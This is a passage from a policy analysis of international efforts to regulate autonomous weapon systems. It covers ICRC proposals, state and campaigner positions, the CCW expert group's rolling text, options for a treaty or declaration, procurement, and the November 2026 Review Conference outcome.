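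The ban covers only weapons that target people directly, so an AWS could still attack a tank with a crew inside. The 2020 report had warned that targeting occupied military vehicles, aircraft and buildings could also raise ethical concerns. The ICRC's restriction to military objects reduces the risk to civilians but does little to protect the tank's crew.

### Unpredictable weapons and stricter limits

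The ICRC's argument for banning unpredictable AWS starts from the rule against indiscriminate weapons. It argues that using a weapon whose effects nobody can predict amounts to firing blindly. In 2025 it listed weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable. Read literally, that could include a weapon whose image-recognition software engineers trained, tested and then froze. The summary it added in March 2026 is more precise, and gives the example of machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation. The experts in Stockholm had been arguing about the same kind of weapon.

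The ICRC has also tightened the limits it proposes for the remaining AWS. In 2021 it suggested limiting targets, for example to objects that are military by nature. By 2025 it wanted states to allow only such targets, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It also wanted weapons to destroy or neutralise themselves where supervision is not feasible. The commander at the forest could still send a weapon against any tank there, provided the forest is free of civilians and the attack is short, confined and supervised. Using a weapon against supply lorries in a town would break the limits on both targets and surroundings.

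The ICRC accepts that a rigorous legal review should already impose many of these limits. It argues that states still need new rules because they disagree about what existing law requires, and reviews by individual governments will not produce a common standard. It also argues that bans work best before armies field a weapon, as with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a precedent for the second tier. It exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition detects and engages a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

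### Where campaigners and states stand

| | Ban AWS that target people? | Ban unpredictable AWS? | New law or existing law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes | Yes | New binding rules that add to existing law |
| Stop Killer Robots and Article 36 | Yes | Yes, if people cannot meaningfully control them | A new treaty |
| United States and United Kingdom, 2019–2022 | No general ban | Only where existing law already forbids them | Existing law, with clarification |

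Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, and it belongs to Stop Killer Robots. Its *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed both the call for new law and the structure of the ICRC's proposals. The campaigners and the ICRC agree on most of the substance but start from different tests. The ICRC asks whether a user can understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects, while campaigners ask whether people can meaningfully control the weapon. A perfectly predictable weapon that nobody can stop might pass the ICRC's test and fail the campaigners' test, although the ICRC would still restrict it through its other limits.

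Some states hold positions close to the campaigners'. In 2021, a group including Argentina, Costa Rica and the Philippines argued for a ban on AWS that target people, and in 2022 several of its members proposed a new CCW protocol.

The United States and the United Kingdom accept that some AWS would be unlawful, but object to treating a whole category as unlawful when better technology or different circumstances could make its use compatible with IHL. The United States also argues that autonomous functions could improve compliance, for example by helping commanders find gaps in their information about a target. That argument is strongest for weapons that attack well-defined military objects, and it doesn't show that a machine could reliably recognise a wounded soldier.

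### The rolling text

The GGE's rolling text follows the two-tier approach but does not adopt all of the ICRC's proposals. It describes the weapons it covers, restates how IHL applies to them, sets out prohibitions and regulations, and deals with practical measures and accountability. The chair presented a revised version to observers on 28 January 2026, according to Acheson's (2026) *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

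In that version, the chair moved "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to AWS. Supporters of a treaty can treat the provision there as a new obligation rather than existing law, while governments that deny IHL requires such control can more easily argue that they have never accepted it. Goussac's view in 2019 was that IHL inherently requires human control, so the provision would fit her view better in the part on existing IHL.

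Most observers who took part thought the revised text was a good basis for negotiations, but some wanted it to be stronger and asked for an explicit ban on autonomous weapons that target people. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and those that do not allow human control. Others objected that the text only recommends legal reviews, testing and training instead of requiring them, and that it leaves out previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The meeting was for campaign groups, international organisations and states outside the CCW, so these criticisms do not show where the treaty's parties disagree.

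Some observers also objected to a clause that lets states develop and acquire prohibited AWS for training and countermeasures. The chair took the clause from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which lets states keep small numbers of the weapons it bans. But that convention also requires states to report what they keep, and the rolling text does not. Acheson reports that critics also argued the clause would make it acceptable to keep weapons that IHL already prohibits.

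## Treaty, declaration or guidance: how states should proceed

The rolling text could become a treaty, a political declaration or guidance on existing law, and states could adopt it outside the CCW. Blanchard and Goussac examined these choices in September 2025. They argued that governments are weighing many other considerations that they rarely mention in Geneva, even though the debate appears to be only about whether to negotiate a legally binding instrument.

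Blanchard and Goussac interviewed diplomats from every regional group in the UN General Assembly in confidence, and also drew on official documents and statements. Confidentiality probably made the diplomats more candid, since delegates to the GGE speak on the record and under time limits, but it also means that nobody can check the results. Blanchard and Goussac do not say how many people they interviewed or from which countries, and they report what "some" or "many" thought without giving numbers. The Netherlands helped pay for the research and also provides the GGE's chair, so the finding that governments favour the CCW deserves some caution.

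### What governments weigh

Blanchard and Goussac sorted the answers into eight factors. They include how much an agreement would forbid and whether it would change what armies do. The sharper disagreements concern timing, the value of small steps, legitimacy and the role of the military powers.

Some interviewees thought a treaty written too early could miss the most common or most worrying uses of AWS. Others expected no progress until an AWS caused a humanitarian disaster. They pointed to cluster munitions, which Israel used in Lebanon in 2006, two years before states concluded a treaty banning them. But if states wait for a disaster, armies may already depend on the weapon by then. The ICRC cites the early ban on blinding lasers as evidence that states need not wait.

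Governments also disagree about whether a weak agreement is worth having. Some think even a non-binding declaration would give later negotiators something to build on. Others fear that reluctant states would use it to argue that they had done their part. One interviewee said it would be unacceptable to prohibit only "non-existent" AWS. The same objection could apply to a two-tier text if its first tier covered only weapons nobody wants, because states could support it without giving anything up.

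Legitimacy is harder to assess because both supporters and critics of the CCW claim it for their side. Supporters say a text adopted without open opposition carries more weight than one adopted over objections, and some think General Assembly votes give a false impression of global agreement. Critics reply that a forum also loses legitimacy when it cannot reach decisions.

Many interviewees considered support from the states most likely to acquire AWS essential, and mentioned China, India, Russia and the United States. That support can be passive. In 1997 the United States helped other states adopt the treaty on anti-personnel mines by withdrawing its proposed changes to the draft, although it never joined the treaty. Some interviewees objected that the military powers have a poor record on IHL and should not have an outsized say in its development.

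A government may also be divided. Interviewees said that foreign ministries tend to stress humanitarian risks while defence ministries stress military usefulness, so a country's position can depend on which ministry leads. Parliaments matter as well. The Dutch parliament called for binding international rules in 2019.

Blanchard and Goussac noticed that no interviewee raised the risk of fragmentation, in which states have different obligations or interpret the same ones differently. This is a serious omission, since allies fighting together could be bound by different rules on which weapons they may launch.

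### Where to negotiate

Governments broadly prefer the CCW, according to Blanchard and Goussac. The military powers take part in it, and its delegates have built up expertise on AWS. It has banned some weapons and restricted others, so governments that see military value in AWS can negotiate there without accepting a general ban.

The case for taking the talks outside the CCW rests largely on who and what the CCW leaves out. A SIPRI backgrounder from February 2025 sets out the complaints and the drawbacks of acting on them. SIPRI lists Goussac as one of its four authors, with Blanchard, Boulanin and Bruun, so it is evidence of her views in the same way as the longer joint reports. The CCW had 127 parties at the time, while the General Assembly has 193 members. The GGE concentrates on IHL, which leaves little room to discuss human rights or the danger that AWS might escalate a crisis. Some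 states have also tried to keep campaigners out of certain sessions.

A wider debate would have drawbacks of its own. For example, armies use AI decision-support systems to suggest targets, and these raise many of the same worries as AWS. But they fall outside the rolling text's description of AWS. Adding them could reopen the argument over what the talks are about and take the GGE "back to square one". More participants and subjects would also make discussions longer or shallower.

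Parallel talks could continue the effort if the CCW failed, but they might duplicate or contradict its work, and they would face the same rivalries between states. They could also lose the support of governments that value the CCW for its narrow scope and consensus rule. In the backgrounder, Goussac and her colleagues gave their own view that any agreement would have "limited efficacy" without the large military powers.

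The General Assembly, which can decide by vote, is the main alternative. But Blanchard and Goussac found that its supporters had no clear long-term plan for it, and that many valued it mainly as a way to put pressure on the talks in Geneva. States could also add AWS to the Assembly's separate talks on military AI. This might make the rules more coherent, but supporters of an AWS treaty resist it because they think it would amount to admitting that the CCW had failed.

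Like-minded governments could design their own process outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Most interviewees thought this unlikely or undesirable until states had exhausted every option within the UN. They expected such a process to be less legitimate and to have difficulty attracting the states that matter most.

### What to adopt

Policymakers told Blanchard and Goussac that a legally binding instrument, either a new CCW protocol or a separate treaty, would have the greatest symbolic and practical impact. Some warned that technology could outpace it during long negotiations. Others thought that if a small group pushed it through, opponents could dismiss it as politically motivated. Interviewees thought the consensus rule and geopolitical tension made a binding instrument unlikely in the short term, and some expected the whole process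 to take another decade.

A political declaration would be quicker to agree, because governments can sign one without taking on legal obligations. It could set expectations and help states prepare for a treaty. But declarations often gain broad support by staying vague, and governments sometimes treat them as the end of the process. Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees wanted a clear plan for what would follow any declaration.

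Guidance would explain how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. The United Kingdom proposed such a document in 2022. Experts have written manuals on the law of naval and cyber warfare. States could also compile examples of how they conduct legal reviews. Guidance creates no obligations by itself, but it can influence how militaries interpret their existing obligations and may contribute to customary law. Interviewees worried that few people besides lawyers would use it, and that it might reflect only the practice of richer countries.

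States could also set up a standing panel to follow the technology, compare testing methods and collect national reports. The Arms Trade Treaty already requires its parties to report. Interviewees considered a panel politically easy and low-risk, and several noted that expert groups had kept other arms control talks going during stalemates. However, a panel could become a substitute for rules.

### The three recommendations

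Blanchard and Goussac do not choose between these options. They first recommend that each government work out what it wants to achieve, consider all the possible forums and outputs, and be as open as possible about its views. They want states to pursue declarations, guidance and other measures alongside the GGE's work, because no single process can address every concern. This is sensible for a foreign ministry with plenty of staff, but a small one may have to choose, and the February backgrounder had warned that parallel talks could waste scarce resources.

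Second, they recommend that anyone who wants an instrument, of any kind and in any forum, build on the rolling text. They see the text as a repository of states' views that will be the first reference point wherever negotiations take place. In September 2025, 39 CCW parties backed the May version in a joint statement. That was less than a third of all parties, so the text had considerable support but not yet a consensus.

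Keeping the text would save years of work, but it has a drawback that Blanchard and Goussac don't discuss. Governments that moved the talks to New York to escape the consensus rule would start from a draft negotiated under that rule, and they would probably want to restore some of what earlier compromises had removed.

They also recommend that states take account of the risks that AWS share with other military uses of AI. AWS and these other uses can both change the part people play in decisions to use force. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets without scrutiny has given up much the same judgement as one who launches an AWS. According to Blanchard and Goussac, governments have tried so hard to avoid duplicating work that they have neglected ways the talks on AWS and the talks on military AI could help each other.

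### Procurement as a way to act at home

Even if governments agree on rules, someone has to apply them to the equipment that armies buy. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that the buying process is a good time to do this. Their report covers military AI in general, including AI in weapons, intelligence and cyber operations. It draws on official documents, a closed workshop, and interviews with procurement officials and other experts.

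International law places few duties on buyers of weapons. The main one is a legal review of "new" weapons, but the treaty that requires it does not define "new". A supplier may keep updating a missile's guidance software for years without changing the missile itself, and it is unclear which updates require another review.

Armed forces want to buy faster. Britain's 2024 procurement model limits equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three. Troops get a basic version early, and the ministry improves it based on experience. The model includes no guidance on how buyers should apply Britain's commitments on responsible AI.

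Goussac and Boulanin think governments can use such reforms to put their commitments into practice, if they design the reforms for that purpose. Buyers should ask whether they need the AI at all, keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. Governments should also publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols.

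A contract for the weapon over the valley could require the supplier to test how often combine harvesters match the target profile for armoured vehicles, and to report the results. The defence ministry would then repeat the tests. The contract could also require a way to stop the weapon, and forbid software changes without another legal review.

No foreign government can veto such a contract, and a ministry can start before states agree on a treaty. But the government that writes the contract also decides how strict it is. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that states under acute security pressure may knowingly accept weaker governance. That limits what procurement can achieve alone, since a government at war may also be the most eager to field AWS. They therefore want states to discuss procurement internationally as well. SIPRI (2026) and Canada's defence department, which had helped fund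 the report, presented it at a side event during the GGE's March session.

### With or without the military powers

A few interviewees wanted like-minded states to make a binding instrument first and press the others to follow. Some noted that disarmament has typically begun with a minority of states or campaigners building pressure. The United Kingdom's decision to support the treaty on cluster munitions, for instance, helped bring in other states with stockpiles.

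The best reply is that a treaty may bind only states that would have shown restraint anyway, and that even they may leave when they feel threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine have moved to leave or suspend the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing security. All six border Russia, which never joined. Treaty supporters can answer that most parties have stayed, and that a rule can change behaviour without binding everyone.

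Interviewees also disagreed about what to learn from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A conference convened by the UN General Assembly negotiated the treaty, so it is a better precedent for majority voting than for leaving the UN, though no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Some interviewees nevertheless believed its supporters had taken the matter outside the UN. They regretted how quickly this had happened and thought the supporters had drafted the treaty in haste.

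Critics of the CCW say its consensus rule lets a few states block what most want, and they cite the overwhelming votes for the General Assembly's resolutions on AWS. Defenders reply that the rule keeps the military powers in the talks, and that a text those powers accept is more likely to restrain them. This argument is strong when the military powers want an agreement, but much weaker when they prefer the present situation, because a state developing AWS loses little by waiting.

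Non-binding guidance can avoid some of these problems. It can draw on what militaries do in practice, and states can revise it more easily than a treaty. Many states might accept it as a description of duties they already have. Treaty supporters reply that guidance cannot settle disputes about what existing law means. If governments disagree about whether "any tank in the forest" is a specific military objective, they will either leave the point out or write something vague enough for both sides to accept. States negotiating a treaty would face the same dispute, but they could create a new rule without first agreeing on what the old one means.

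### The decision of November 2026

According to Reaching Critical Will, the GGE held its last sessions under the old mandate from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair planned to skip the general debate in March, take comments on each part of the text and then look for compromises. Reaching Critical Will also reported that he hoped to send a finished text to the CCW Review Conference in November. In a United Nations transcript, he described the three-year process as "demanding and often challenging".

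At the Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that more than 100 states had pressed for new law. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

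An all-night session ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November without overcoming Russia's objections to a treaty mandate. The conference instead gave experts two years to draw up rules, without deciding whether those rules would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blamed Russia for the failure to start formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including Russia and the United States.

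Reporters disagreed about whether this was a collapse or an advance, and the wording partly supports both views. Under the old mandate, the GGE was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations record. Under the new mandate, as quoted by the Guardian, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. States have moved from listing possible elements to drafting a document, though any party can still block it and it may not be binding. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

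Blanchard and Goussac had foreseen much of this. Their interviewees expected the consensus rule and geopolitical tension to hinder a treaty, and Blanchard and Goussac had listed several possible mandates between simple renewal and formal negotiations. The November proposals differed in length as well as legal form, which fits their claim that the debate involves more than a yes or no to a treaty. But when states had to decide, they fought mainly over whether to commit to a treaty, so that choice was less false than Blanchard and Goussac had suggested.

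The outcome also tests their view that progress was slow because of a lack of political will and leadership rather than a lack of common ground. By November a large majority of states had the will, and seven governments had offered leadership, but Russia and the United States wanted something different. Common ground on the forum and the two-tier structure did not settle whether the rules should be binding.

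Before the conference, many governments hesitated to start a formal process in New York because they did not want to prejudge the GGE's work. Under the new mandate, they can give the same reason for waiting until 2028. Treaty supporters who want to avoid another two years of possible vetoes would have to accept the loss of support that Goussac and her colleagues warned about in 2025.

States will have an earlier chance to act on the recommendation about military AI. On 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution mandating structured dialogues on the subject in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, according to SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). Governments will therefore discuss military AI in the same city and years as they draft rules on AWS.
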